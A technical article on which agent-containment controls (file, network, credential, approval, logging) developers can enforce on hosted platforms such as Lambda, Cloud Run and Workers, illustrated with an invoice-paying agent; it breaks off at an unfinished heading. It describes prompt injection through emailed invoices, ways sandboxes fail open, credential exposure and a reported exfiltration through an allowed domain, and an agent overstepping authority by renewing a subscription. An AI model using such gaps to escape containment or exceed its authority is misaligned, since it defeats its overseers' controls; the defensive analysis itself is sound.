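# How hosting platforms limit the safety controls an agent developer can apply

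## What does an agent developer control when someone else runs the machine?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, software tools carry it out, and the result goes back to the model, which chooses the next action. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses Simon Willison's shorter definition: an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model can misread its task or obey instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document it reads (prompt injection). Developers therefore set limits that hold whatever the model decides, which is called containment. Many of these limits are operating system functions that only the system's administrator can set. A developer who runs an agent on a cloud service, or inside other people's web browsers, is not that administrator. The host, meaning the company or software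 that runs the environment where the agent's code executes, determines which limits the developer can still apply.

An agent that pays a company's bills might read emailed invoices, then write and run a short Python program to extract the amounts and compare them with purchase orders. It would then call one payments service to pay the supplier. If a software firm built and configured the agent, that firm is the developer, and the company whose money the agent spends is the deployer. Many organisations are both.

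In this arrangement, the model only produces text. The harness is the software that connects the model to its instructions, tools and execution environment. It fetches the email, passes it to the model, receives Python in reply and sends that code to the runtime, which executes it. A runtime may be a container, a virtual machine or the engine of a programming language. The kernel, the core of the operating system, sits beneath the runtime, and every ordinary program must go through it to open a file or a network connection. Isolation comes from the execution environment and the controls around it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, warns that a harness alone does not isolate anything.

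An isolation boundary is a line that the Python code cannot cross unless the mechanism enforcing it has a flaw. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) sorts boundaries by whether they lie within a kernel that several workloads share, inside a language runtime, or between workloads that each have their own kernel. A permission is a rule about what the code may do within its boundary, such as reading purchase orders but not the payroll. An enforcement point is a component that can block an action. The kernel can block access to the payroll file, a network proxy can block a connection, and the payments service can reject a transfer above a set amount.

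A developer can write "never pay a new supplier" in the model's instructions, but that sentence doesn't enforce the rule. Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup*, a page for developers on its agent platform, states that "Model behavior is not a security control". Pirch and colleagues observe that such instructions act only through the model, so later text can override them. They examined four widely used open-source agents and found that all four enforced their file rules at the same privilege level as the code that processed incoming messages, whereas an operating system would have separated the two.

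### Who holds each layer

Several layers lie between the hardware and a payment, and whoever controls a layer can set its rules. The table shows who usually controls each layer in six places where the invoice agent might run.

| Where the agent runs | Hardware and virtualization | Kernel | Runtime | Harness | Rules on tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own server | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
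| Rented virtual machine | Host | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Serverless function | Host | Host | Host | Developer | Developer |
| Isolate | Host | Host | Host | Developer | Developer |
| Web browser | Device's owner | Device's owner | Browser vendor | Developer | Developer, within what the browser and user allow |
| Managed agent platform | Host | Host | Host | Host | Developer, through the host's settings |

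Developers lose the most control when they move from a rented virtual machine to a serverless function, which is code that the host starts on demand. Under *Shared responsibility model*, from Amazon's cloud division AWS, the provider manages everything from the virtualization layer to the building, and the customer manages the guest operating system, its security patches and the firewall settings. For Lambda, AWS's serverless product, *The Shared Responsibility Model* makes AWS responsible for the operating system and the application platform as well. The customer keeps the code and the rules on who may access what. The Lambda developer guide tells customers "you are responsible only for your code", but this also means that they can't configure the kernel, because AWS administers it.

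An isolate is a separate memory space inside one language engine, and a host can run many customers' isolates in a single process. The invoice agent's code would have no operating system to configure there, only the engine and any interfaces the host has added. A browser engine is similar, but its vendor has less freedom to remove interfaces. Cloudflare's *Security model* explains that Workers, the company's isolate service, left out precise timers and multi-threading from the start to make certain attacks between customers harder. Browsers cannot remove these functions because existing web applications depend on them.

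On a managed agent platform, the host runs the harness as well as the machine. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* presents this as saving developers work, because Anthropic maintains the harness as its models change. The developer configures an agent, an environment and a session.

Some products fit more than one row, because who controls the kernel depends on the deployment option. With *Self-hosted sandboxes*, Anthropic still runs the agent, but tool execution, files and network traffic move to the developer's infrastructure. Anthropic's *Security model* for that arrangement makes the developer responsible for hardening the environment, limiting outgoing traffic, storing the service key and retaining logs, and adds that Anthropic does not inspect the developer's environment image. Amazon's agent platform, AgentCore Runtime, offers a similar choice. Its standard form runs each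 session on Amazon's infrastructure in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel. AWS's *Security model and permissions for Runtime Instances* describes another form, in which the agents run on machines in the customer's own account.

### Five controls and the power each one needs

Containing the invoice agent comes down to five controls: file access, network destinations, credentials, approval of actions, and logging with the power to stop.

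A file rule needs a kernel or runtime that checks each attempt to open a file. On their own server, developers can place only the purchase orders in the agent's environment and make them read-only. They may not need administrator rights to do this. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) introduces a tool that has the Linux kernel enforce file, network and system-call rules without root privileges or a container image. The tool does need a Linux kernel that accepts such rules from an ordinary program.

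Control over network destinations (egress control) depends on closing every route except one. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* describes a container with no external network, connected by a single socket to an outside proxy that holds the list of approved domains. Telling programs to use a proxy is weaker, because some ignore the setting and connect directly. The developer therefore needs control over the container's network or a firewall around it. A finer rule, such as letting the agent look up a payment but not make one, also requires the proxy to decrypt web traffic, which is normally encrypted. To allow this, the developer must install the proxy's certificate inside the agent's environment.

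To keep the payments key out of the agent's Python code, a developer can use a credential broker, a service outside the agent's environment that adds the key to approved requests on their way out. The developer needs somewhere outside the isolation boundary to run the broker and a way to force requests through it. Hosts sometimes put credentials inside the boundary by design. AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* warns that any code in the microVM can obtain the credentials of the agent's role, and advises developers to give that role as few rights as possible. AWS offers a separate service to manage keys for outside services.

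Approval means holding a payment until a person or a fixed rule allows it. The harness can do this for the tool calls that pass through it. But if the Python code can reach the payments service with a valid key, the harness receives only a request to run Python, and the payment goes through without a prompt. Approval in the harness therefore depends on the network and credential controls. The receiving service can also hold payments for approval, and OpenAI advises putting controls as close as possible to the effect they limit, with payment thresholds enforced on the payment itself. The same reasoning applies to agents that operate websites. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes ceLLMate, which restricts web requests instead of clicks because any change to a site has to reach the site's servers as a request.

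Human approval is a weaker safeguard than it appears in a system diagram. *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users of Anthropic's coding agent approved roughly 93% of permission prompts, and that they paid less attention the more prompts they saw. Most of the requests may have been harmless, so the approval rate does not show how many approvals were mistakes. Still, these findings suggest that requiring a person to approve every invoice would soon provide little protection.

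Logging an agent's actions requires a recorder that the agent's code cannot alter, and stopping the agent requires authority over its running process. Strong isolation can interfere with logging. Anthropic's desktop product Claude Cowork at first ran entirely inside a virtual machine, and corporate customers found that their monitoring software could not monitor activity inside it. Anthropic now lets administrators export event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not live monitoring. Ending a task may leave a token valid at another service, and revoking a token does not halt work already under way, so OpenAI treats ending tasks and revoking tokens as separate operations. If the invoice agent begins paying bills twice, someone must end its process, which the host runs, and someone must cancel its access at the payments service, which the host may have no power to do.

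### Removed, replaced or operated by the host

A host that controls the kernel or runtime may remove a safety control altogether. AgentCore Runtime offers persistent file systems for agent sessions, and the usual command for setting file permissions runs there without an error. According to AWS, the system stores the permissions but does not enforce them within the session, where every access check succeeds because the agent is the only user in the microVM. A developer who used this command to make the list of approved suppliers read-only would see the correct setting on inspection and might not look for another method, but the agent could still change the list.

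On Cloudflare Workers, the host replaces the developer's control with a different one. Workers code cannot access the machine's disk or network directly. It must use interfaces that Cloudflare designed to allow only permitted operations. Cloudflare sums up the principle as "No API means no access". Outgoing web requests pass through a local proxy, which checks that they are not addressed to internal services and labels each one with the Worker that sent it, so that Cloudflare can trace abuse. The invoice agent could not read the host's files there, however badly its developer had configured it. But the proxy only checks whether an address is a legitimate destination for any customer, and the developer needed to check whether an invoice agent has a reason to contact it.

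In other cases the host operates the control and lets the developer change some of the settings. Developers on Anthropic's managed platform choose between "limited" and "unrestricted" networking and, under the limited option, list the sites their agent may reach. A separate switch adds a set of software registries and code-hosting sites that Anthropic maintains and can change. The switch must be on for the platform to install a Python package before the agent starts, even if the developer has already listed the registry by name. If the invoice agent needs such a package, it therefore also gains access to GitHub and several other code hosts. The platform does not keep past versions of an environment's configuration, so developers who want to know later which rules applied to a session have to keep their own record.

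### Tenant isolation and the wrong supplier

Hosts build isolation boundaries mainly to keep their customers, or tenants, apart. AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents* says that each session gets its own microVM to prevent one user's agent from reaching another user's data. Anthropic similarly says that the container where claude.ai runs code protects Anthropic's infrastructure and "each tenant from one another". This isolation benefits every customer, and few could build it themselves.

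Even a virtual machine that isolates an agent's code perfectly can't stop the agent from paying a forged invoice. Suppose an invoice arrives with a real supplier's name and a stranger's bank account. The agent reads it, its Python code matches the total to a purchase order, and the payments service receives a well-formed request with a valid key. The money goes to the stranger. The virtual machine has worked as intended, because no code crossed its boundary and no other tenant was affected.

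Prasakis distinguishes boundaries by the direction they face. One faces the host machine and protects it from the agent. Another faces the network and protects both the data inside the sandbox and the outside parties the agent might harm. A separate kernel strengthens the host boundary but doesn't help enforce a rule about which bank accounts may receive money.

An agent can also exceed its authority without an attacker being involved. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that it can continue its work. The vendor and the amount may both be within the rules, but the renewal commits the company to a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of overreach, also distinguishes between what an agent can do and what it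 has authority to do. Its test environment leaves both an unauthorised action and a legitimate way to finish the task technically possible, and records whether the agent takes the unauthorised action.

Permissions that look sensible individually can also fail in combination. Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, points out that an agent may be allowed to read a confidential file and to send an email, but doing one after the other may be a leak. Something similar happened in Claude Cowork. An outside researcher showed that files could leave through a domain the product needed to reach. Anthropic writes that the sandbox "worked perfectly", but the list of permitted destinations failed because it checked where a request was going and not whose account it served. Anthropic had to make the repair because it operated the proxy, which now passes only requests that carry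 the session's own token.

A developer with full control of the kernel could have stopped the payment to the stranger only by cutting off the payments service altogether. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, argue that a process, the unit an operating system manages, carries no information about what the program is trying to achieve or on whose behalf. From the kernel, the developer can detect a connection to the payments service but can't distinguish one supplier from another. Sharma and Shah propose that a separate, deterministic layer check the model's output before software acts on it. For the invoice agent, that layer would compare the bank account with the supplier's record and hold any payment where the two differ.

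Errico lists four places to put such a check: a gateway between the agent and its tools, a code library inside the agent, a monitor in the kernel, and an integration from the agent software's vendor. A developer who doesn't control the kernel loses only the kernel monitor outright. The gateway is probably the best replacement for the invoice agent, since it can read the payee's details and the agent's code cannot rewrite the gateway. But it works only if the Python has no other way to reach the payments service. On a hosted machine, the host often controls whether other routes are blocked.

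## Which operating-system controls are lost on serverless functions and hosted containers?

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are coding agents that can each create a sandbox on a Linux machine. They use kernel features that are available without administrator rights, as long as the machine's operator has left them on. On a developer's own computer, setting up the sandbox usually takes little more than installing a package. Hosts of serverless functions and containers often turn some of these kernel features off, partly because the features expose more of a kernel that several customers may share.

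### Building a sandbox on Linux

Both tools rely on bubblewrap, a small program that starts another program with a restricted view of the machine. It first creates namespaces. As Browserbase's *What is Firecracker* explains, a process inside a namespace gets a private version of some part of the system, such as the list of running processes, the network or the mounted file systems. For example, when the invoice agent's harness runs a Python program to extract amounts from a bill, giving that program its own process namespace prevents it from seeing the harness or interfering with it.

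Creating most namespaces requires CAP_SYS_ADMIN, the broadest of the roughly 40 privileges that make up administrator rights on Linux. Bubblewrap avoids this requirement by first creating a user namespace, where the program has administrator rights over the new namespaces but remains an ordinary user on the rest of the machine. OpenAI found that Codex failed in containers where it ran as root without CAP_SYS_ADMIN, because bubblewrap skips the user namespace when root starts it. Codex now explicitly requests a user namespace every time.

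The host must therefore let ordinary programs create user namespaces. Ubuntu 24.04 blocks this by default through AppArmor, a kernel module that restricts individual programs, so an administrator has to load a profile that exempts bubblewrap. Docker containers often block it too. The example configuration in *Running Codex CLI in Devcontainers and Docker Sandboxes* (2026) gives the container CAP_SYS_ADMIN and turns off Docker's system-call filter so that the sandbox inside can start. Weakening the container in this way may be acceptable inside a virtual machine that the developer owns, but it looks like a poor choice where the container is all that separates the agent from a shared kernel.

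Bubblewrap then uses mounts to control which files the program can reach. According to OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox*, Codex first mounts the whole file system read-only, then mounts the working folders again as writable, and then makes sensitive folders inside them, such as the Git history, read-only again. Narrower rules take precedence over broader ones, so a developer could open an invoices folder for writing, close a payroll folder inside it and reopen a single subfolder of that. If a protected path does not exist yet, Codex mounts an empty device over the missing name to stop the agent from creating it. Finally, Codex mounts a fresh copy of /proc, the directory where Linux provides information about running processes. The host must permit mounts inside the new namespace, and unprivileged containers commonly block the one for /proc.

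According to Anthropic, a sandboxed command in Claude Code can by default write only to the working folder and a few others, but it can read nearly the entire computer, including files that hold credentials. If the payments key is stored in a file, the developer has to add a rule to protect it.

Both tools can control network access by running the command in a network namespace whose only route out is a relay to a proxy outside the sandbox. A program that ignores its proxy settings therefore cannot connect. Most database drivers ignore those settings, so they fail even when their destination is on the approved list. An invoice agent that looks up purchase orders in a database would have to run the query outside the sandbox or get the data through a web interface.

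The proxy's checks are also incomplete. Claude Code's proxy checks the site name a program requests but does not decrypt the traffic by default, so approving a broad domain such as github.com can let data out. Codex looks up an address before connecting and blocks names that lead to private networks. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* calls this lookup a best-effort check. It advises developers who face hostile name servers to "enforce egress controls at a lower layer too", but on a hosted machine the host controls that layer.

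The last part of the sandbox is seccomp, which filters system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel. A program gives the kernel a list of calls to refuse from then on, and neither the program nor anything it starts can remove the filter. Codex first gives up the ability to gain new privileges, then installs a filter on network calls. Once its relay to the proxy is working, the filter also blocks new Unix sockets, which connect programs on the same machine. Some of these sockets lead to powerful services. Access to Docker's socket, for example, amounts to access to the whole machine. In Claude Code, the seccomp filter is a separate, optional component. The host must provide a kernel with seccomp and a container profile that lets programs install filters.

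An ordinary program can also use Landlock, a kernel feature, to permanently limit its own access to folders and, in newer versions, to network ports, without creating a namespace. Codex uses it as a fallback on machines where bubblewrap cannot work.

### When the host refuses

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. If it is turned on but cannot start because a package is missing or the platform is unsupported, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the `failIfUnavailable` setting is enabled. That setting makes Claude Code exit instead, and Anthropic suggests it for organisations that require sandboxing.

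An unprivileged container causes a different failure. Bubblewrap is present but cannot mount the fresh /proc, so each sandboxed command fails with an error instead of running unprotected. The model may then retry the same command outside the sandbox. This retry needs a person's approval in manual mode, but it runs without a prompt in the mode that bypasses permissions or when an existing rule allows the command. Turning off allowUnsandboxedCommands prevents these retries. An unattended invoice agent would need both settings, since one governs a sandbox that cannot start and the other governs a command that fails inside it.

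Anthropic offers a weaker sandbox mode for unprivileged containers, enableWeakerNestedSandbox, which reuses the container's existing /proc. Commands can then read information about other processes that a fresh /proc would hide. Anthropic writes that the option "considerably weakens security" and says it should be used only in containers that already provide the isolation the developer needs.

Codex has the opposite default. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, sandboxing is automatic in the standard permissions mode, and Codex warns at startup if bubblewrap is missing or cannot create a user namespace. OpenAI's *Permissions* adds that a restricted container host can force Codex onto its compatibility paths, where it rejects file policies it cannot enforce. A developer who allows access to a folder but blocks one file inside it may therefore have the policy rejected rather than partly enforced.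 In an earlier version, when the kernel denied user namespaces, Codex skipped the read-only mounts and continued with Landlock alone.

If a container blocks the sandbox completely, OpenAI advises developers to rely on the container as the boundary and run Codex in "danger-full-access" mode. It adds that a malicious project could then send out anything in the container, including Codex's own credentials, so developers should do this only with trusted code repositories. That condition is hard for an invoice agent to meet because its input is mail from strangers.

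Some software stops running commands when its sandbox fails. In the forum thread *Linux sandbox*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity reported that every command failed immediately after a June 2026 release broke the sandbox's mounts. The user could not even ask the agent for the status of a code repository. This is only one complaint, but it shows why vendors hesitate to make stopping the default. People experience it as a broken product, and some will turn the sandbox off for good.

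Continuing without a sandbox is defensible on a laptop, where the user is present to see the warning and answer permission prompts. These safeguards are mostly missing when a server starts the agent unattended. The warning goes into a log that nobody may read until after an incident, and the developer still believes that a file rule is in force. If the agent refuses to start, the supplier gets paid a day late and someone looks into why. Refusal seems clearly better for unattended work, and the developer should check that the agent does refuse by removing bubblewrap from a trial deployment.

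Even when Claude Code's sandbox works, it covers only shell commands and the processes they start, while file tools and any local tool servers run outside it. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* therefore says this sandbox is not enough by itself for fully unattended runs and recommends putting the whole program in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime. The runtime is stricter. With no settings file, it blocks all network access and most file writes, and with an invalid file, it refuses to start. Anthropic cautions that a clean start does not prove that the developer's settings have loaded.

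### Firecracker and gVisor

Cloud hosts cannot rely on each customer to build a sandbox, so they put one around the whole workload. AWS uses Firecracker, a program of about 50,000 lines of Rust that runs small virtual machines called microVMs. The processor's virtualization features separate each microVM's kernel from the host's. When the invoice agent's Python code opens a file, the request goes to the kernel inside the microVM. An attacker who took over that kernel would still need to exploit a second flaw, in Firecracker or in the host kernel's virtualization layer, to reach another customer. Firecracker also emulates very few devices, which leaves less code to attack.

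Google's gVisor isolates a program without a full virtual machine. It intercepts the program's system calls and handles them in its own kernel, which runs as an ordinary process and passes only a limited set of requests to the host kernel. In their comparison of sandboxes for agents, Wang and Zheng say gVisor isolates programs better than a plain container but is less compatible and slower, particularly for software build tools. They put startup time at about 100 milliseconds for Firecracker, 200 for gVisor, and 30 for bubblewrap and similar launchers.

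A Firecracker microVM runs a real Linux kernel, so namespaces and Landlock can exist there, but the developer's code can use them only if the host gives it enough rights. Under gVisor, a kernel function exists only if gVisor's programmers have written their own version of it.

### AWS Lambda functions

Lambda functions run in Firecracker microVMs, but under a Linux user with minimal permissions. Deploying a function as a container image does not make Docker's options available, though developers sometimes expect it to. In the AWS forum thread *Lambda container based function needs privileged and device dev fuse*, a user who asked for privileged mode was told that the container is "just a packaging construct". Lambda runs the code as it would run code from a zip file. Developers cannot add capabilities or relax the system-call filter, so a sandbox that needs either change cannot start. Serverless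 Framework, a deployment tool, likewise directs developers elsewhere when a process needs operating-system capabilities that functions do not grant.

Without any setup by the developer, AWS Lambda lets a function's code write only to the temporary folder /tmp, whose size can be set from 512 to 10,240 megabytes (AWS, *Configure ephemeral storage for Lambda functions*). Python that an attacker has influenced therefore cannot rewrite the program files of the invoice agent's harness, but it can read them and anything else the harness can read.

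It may also find data left over from earlier calls. AWS reuses an execution environment for later calls to save time, and a single process handles all of them, so both memory and /tmp can carry over. Sonar's *RSPEC 7620*, a rule for checking code automatically, warns that this can leak sensitive data from one call to the next. One supplier's bill could still be in /tmp when the agent reads another's. This risk is serious for a software firm that runs the agent for many client companies. AWS (2025) has since added a tenant isolation mode that separates calls by customer or end user. Firms previously had to create a separate function for each customer.

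Lambda puts temporary keys for the function's role in environment variables, which offer little protection because every program the harness starts inherits them unless the harness removes them. Claude Code can remove named variables before it runs a sandboxed command, and a developer can add the same feature to any harness with a few lines of code and no special privileges. But the kernel generally lets programs of the same user inspect one another, so a program may still be able to read the keys from the harness's process. A separate process namespace with a fresh /proc would have prevented this. The keys can remain valid for up to 12 hours, long after the function has ended.

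The developer can attach the function to a private network and apply firewall rules there, but those rules apply to the whole function. The harness has to contact the model provider and the payments service, so the Python can contact them too. Bubblewrap could have given the Python a namespace with no network while the harness kept its connections. This loss is easy to overlook because AWS maintains a strong boundary around the function. Inside that boundary, the developer has no equally strong way to separate the harness from the code it runs. Running the Python in a second function, with no role permissions and no outside access, would restore that separation but make the system more complicated.

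Security monitoring is limited for the same reason. Many companies monitor their servers with sensors that load small programs into the kernel. Wang and Zheng note that installing security rules this way generally requires root access or a specific capability, and function code has neither. The developer can collect the harness's logs and AWS's records of calls to AWS services, but not an independent record of each file the Python code opened. An attacker who controls the harness can falsify its logs.

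The time limit is a crude way to stop an agent. According to AWS's *Understanding the Lambda execution environment lifecycle*, a call may last up to 15 minutes by default, while durable functions, a newer type that saves its state between steps, can run for up to a year. Durable functions suit approvals, since a manager may not review a large payment until the next morning, but they remove the assurance that a misbehaving agent will stop within 15 minutes. A developer who notices trouble in an ordinary function can block new calls, but a call already running generally continues until it finishes or reaches its limit.

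In return, developers get protection that few could build themselves. AWS dedicates each microVM to a single customer account and never shares an execution environment between functions. It patches the kernel and, for functions deployed as zip files, maintains the rest of the operating system. Developers who deploy container images have to rebuild them on a patched base. AWS also disables human access to the machines that run customers' functions, scans its software for vulnerabilities and commissions an attack exercise every year. Because environments are short-lived, malicious code has less time to establish itself in one, although reuse between calls weakens this benefit.

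Lambda does not always provide this isolation boundary. With Lambda Managed Instances, functions run in containers on machines that several of the customer's functions share. AWS's *Security and permissions* states that these containers do not isolate workloads and that all functions in the same pool must be mutually trusted. An invoice agent that runs generated code should therefore not share a pool with the payroll system.

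### More control in Lambda MicroVMs

On 22 June, AWS (2026) announced Lambda MicroVMs, a different product aimed at code from users and AI systems. MicroVMs use the same Firecracker boundary as functions, but AWS gives the developer "full operating system capabilities" inside it, including the right to mount file systems and install system packages. AWS describes a complete Amazon Linux 2023 system that starts from the developer's own image and lasts up to eight hours in total.

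Early reports support this. Cui (2026), in *What you need to know about Lambda MicroVMs*, reports that the engineer Aidan Steele ran Docker inside a MicroVM and connected to a command line there. Steele also found that AWS blocks all outgoing UDP traffic by default, which stops containers inside the MicroVM from looking up site names until the developer works around it. Otherwise, the developer can configure outgoing access to either the public internet or their private network. An invoice agent connected to the public internet without further rules could contact far more sites than it needs.

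A developer can probably rebuild most of the bubblewrap sandbox here, since the necessary rights exist inside the guest. The harness and the Python code could run as different Linux users with separate files, and the Python code could have no network access. The developer can also leave out the execution role, which AWS's *Security and permissions* for this product describes as optional, so that the MicroVM holds no AWS keys for the agent's code to find.

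With this additional control, the developer's application must also assign each MicroVM to a client, start it and remove it afterwards. A mistake in this work could show one client's invoices to another even if Firecracker works correctly. Cui contrasts this with AgentCore Runtime, which uses the same kind of microVM but restricts more of what happens inside it. Products built on the same isolation technology can therefore differ greatly in what they let the developer enforce.

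### Google Cloud Run and headless Chrome

Google Cloud Run runs a developer's container on demand and offers two execution environments. The first generation uses gVisor, and the second runs the container on a full Linux kernel in a virtual machine. A sandboxing tool that fails in the first generation because gVisor lacks a kernel function it needs may work in the second. The container can run as root in either environment, but this root user has no authority over Google's host, and the developer cannot install a sensor on that host.

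Cloud Run restricts file writes less than Lambda does. A container can write anywhere in its file system, and the changes are held in memory until the instance stops. The Python code could therefore alter the harness's files if both run as the same user, so the developer has to prevent this by setting file ownership when building the image. An instance can also handle many requests at once, so two clients' invoices might be in its memory together unless the developer limits it to one request at a time.

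A web request to Cloud Run can last up to 60 minutes. As on Lambda, the developer can route outgoing traffic through a private network with firewall rules, and those rules apply to the whole container. Unlike on Lambda, the code gets credentials by asking a metadata server, a local address that Google provides inside the environment, for a token belonging to the service's account. Cleaning the environment variables does not protect the token, because any program in the container that can reach the address can request one. Claude Code's proxy refuses hostnames that resolve to such addresses, but the developer loses this protection when the network part of the sandbox cannot start. The remedy is to give the service account almost no permissions.

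Headless Chrome, the browser without a visible window that many agents use to read websites, runs into the same obstacles as bubblewrap. Chrome isolates the processes that handle web pages with user namespaces, or with a helper program that has administrator rights, and adds a seccomp filter. The Antigravity user mentioned above had to adjust both AppArmor and the permissions on Chrome's helper to get the tool working on Ubuntu. In Lambda functions, developers normally start Chrome with its sandbox off, and many Cloud Run images do the same. A malicious page then needs only one browser flaw to reach the agent's files and role credentials, although the host's boundary still protects other customers. A Lambda MicroVM should be able to run Chrome with its sandbox on, given the rights available there, which is a good reason to use one for an agent that opens links from invoices.

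### Confining code without privileges

Wang and Zheng's Sandlock, a tool for confining code without root privileges, also works without namespaces. The kernel uses Landlock and a seccomp filter to enforce rules that a developer can set in advance, such as which folders are readable. When a decision depends on what the program does, such as which address it tries to contact, the kernel pauses the program's system call until a supervisor process outside the sandbox responds.

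A well-known weakness of this arrangement is that a program can request a connection to an approved address, then swap in another address between the check and the connection. Sandlock's supervisor copies the address once, checks its own copy and makes the connection for the program, so a later swap has no effect. It also looks up approved site names once at the start and keeps the results, so an attacker can't redirect a name afterwards. With a certificate installed in the sandbox, it can also limit web requests by method and path.

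Sandlock can also divide a job into stages with different rights. The invoice agent's first stage could read the emailed bill with no network access, then pass the extracted amounts to a second stage that can reach the payments service but never opens the email. Instructions hidden in the bill would then have no direct way to use the network. Wang and Zheng note that Sandlock restricts what each stage can do but does not control the content that passes between them. A forged bank account number would therefore reach the second stage just as a genuine one would.

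Sandlock's measured overhead is small. On a workstation with a six-core AMD processor and Linux 6.18, it added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a simple command, and the complete run was 44 times faster than in Docker. Redis, an in-memory database, handled 75,200 write requests a second under Sandlock and 75,500 without it, a difference within the noise, while Docker reached about 76% of the unprotected speed. Checking each network message through the supervisor slows programs more. A small round trip between two local programs rose from 20 to 55 microseconds, which hardly matters for an agent that waits seconds for a model's reply.

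There is less evidence about security. Wang and Zheng ran ten checks, such as reading a forbidden file or connecting to an unapproved host, and Sandlock gave the right result in all ten. These checks confirm that the rules work as written, but not that Sandlock withstands a deliberate attack. Its threat model also excludes kernel flaws, and its memory and process limits guard against careless code more than hostile code. Wang and Zheng recommend a microVM where hostile customers share a machine.

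Sandlock needs no privileges, but it still depends on the host's kernel. It requires Linux 6.12 or later with a recent version of Landlock, and will not run on anything older. On Lambda, AWS provides the kernel. Amazon Linux 2023 launched with version 6.1, which is too old, and although AWS has since added newer kernels, a function's developer cannot install one. Under gVisor, Sandlock would depend on Google having reproduced Landlock and the mechanism that pauses system calls. Some of Sandlock's functions also use ptrace, the interface through which one program inspects another. Where a host blocks ptrace, Sandlock denies the affected calls, so if a developer relies on inspecting each command before it starts, no commands will start. Sandlock includes a command that reports which features a machine supports. Running it on the actual host, rather than on a laptop, would quickly show whether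 Sandlock is an option.

### The invoice agent on the five controls

The table scores what the developer can enforce on the agent's Python in each environment with the tools available inside it.

| Control | Lambda function | Cloud Run | Lambda MicroVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| File access | Partial: writing only to /tmp, but the Python can read the harness's files | Partial: depends on file ownership in the image and on the execution environment | Strong: separate users and mounts |
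| Network destinations | Partial: one set of rules for harness and Python together | Partial: one set of rules for harness and Python together | Strong: separate rules inside, plus the host's network settings |
| Credentials | Weak: role keys in environment variables | Weak: tokens from the metadata server | Strong for AWS keys: the developer can omit the role |
| Approval of actions | Partial: the Python can bypass the harness if it obtains a payments key | Partial: same weakness | Partial: strong only if the developer keeps the key from the Python |
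| Logging and stopping | Weak: no kernel sensor, and a running call may last until its time limit | Weak: no sensor on the host, though the developer can shut down the service | Good: sensors inside the guest, and a command to end the session |

The function protects credentials poorly, mainly because the harness and the Python code share an environment. If the role can only write logs, an attacker can do little with stolen role keys. The payments key matters far more, so on a function or in Cloud Run the developer should keep it out of the environment and store it with a credential broker that runs elsewhere.

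A Lambda MicroVM gets its better scores only if the developer sets up the restrictions. If the developer gives it open internet access, attaches a role with broad permissions, and runs the harness and the Python as the same user, the invoice agent has fewer restrictions than a plain function would have imposed and can run for up to eight hours.

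## What can a developer enforce in WebAssembly and JavaScript isolates?

On a Lambda function, the developer has no strong way to separate the invoice agent's harness from the code that the model writes. WebAssembly and JavaScript isolates create that separation inside the language runtime, so it doesn't depend on user namespaces, mounts or administrator rights. But the generated code loses access to most operating system features. It can affect the outside world only through the functions that someone gives it, so much of its safety depends on which functions that person chooses.

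### How WebAssembly confines a module

WebAssembly is a compact instruction format that compilers can produce from Rust, C, Go and other languages. A runtime such as the open-source Wasmtime loads a compiled file (a module) and runs it inside an ordinary process. The program that contains the runtime is called the embedder, which for the invoice agent could be the harness.

Each running module has its own linear memory, a block of bytes numbered from zero. Every instruction that reads or writes data gives a position in that block, and the runtime halts the module if the position lies outside it. The module therefore cannot address the harness's memory, where the payments key may be. The module's executable code also lies outside the block, so a bug that overwrites the module's data cannot add new instructions, though it can still corrupt the module's results. Linear memory does not separate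 two clients' invoices within a module, so the harness should start a fresh module for each client.

WebAssembly's instruction format contains no system calls, so a module cannot open a file, read the clock or contact a server unless the embedder supplies a function for it. The module file lists the functions it needs, called imports, and the embedder connects each one to its own code before the module starts. An import list starts empty, whereas a seccomp filter like the one in Codex removes some calls from a long existing list. A newer packaging standard, the component model, adds typed descriptions of these functions. In wasmCloud, an open-source platform for such components, each component runs in its own sandbox and interacts with others over those typed interfaces, according to CNCF's *wasmCloud Self-assessment*.

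### Granting one folder or one destination

Many programs need access to files and a network, which WASI, the WebAssembly System Interface, provides through a standard set of imports. Its function for opening files requires both a path and a handle to a folder, so a module without a handle cannot open any file. The embedder opens a folder, such as the one holding the purchase orders, and gives the module a handle to it. To read an order, the module passes that handle with a path inside the folder, and the runtime rejects any path that leads outside it.

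A handle of this kind is a capability, which both identifies a resource and grants the right to use it. Cloudflare describes the same design for a possible future file interface in Workers, in which an object representing a directory would have functions to open its contents but none to reach the parent directory.

The embedder can limit network access by withholding the connection functions, checking each address, or supplying only a web request function that checks the destination against a list. Wassette, an open-source runtime for agent tools, lets developers make these choices in a policy file. The example in Microsoft's *What is Wassette?* gives a tool read and write access to a workspace folder, read access to one configuration file, and a connection to one host. A policy for an invoice tool could similarly allow read access to the purchase orders and a connection to the payments service.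 But if its network rule named only a host, as in Microsoft's example, the policy could not distinguish looking up a payment from making one.

### Writing the import list or accepting the host's

Developers who embed a WebAssembly runtime write the import list themselves. They can do this on their own server, in a container and probably inside a Lambda function, where bubblewrap cannot start. The harness would then keep the payments key and the network connection out of the generated code's reach. Developers also have to keep the runtime patched, because a flaw in it could expose the memory of the harness, which runs in the same process.

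A developer who rents an isolate on Cloudflare Workers has to accept the host's list, but Cloudflare also does the patching. Workers run on V8, the JavaScript engine Google built for Chrome, which has a large attack surface. Google publishes security fixes to everyone at once, so attackers can study a fix before others have installed it. Cloudflare says its own delay is under 24 hours, and cites 15 days for Chrome. Few developers who embed an engine themselves could patch as quickly as Cloudflare.

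### IronClaw and Wassette

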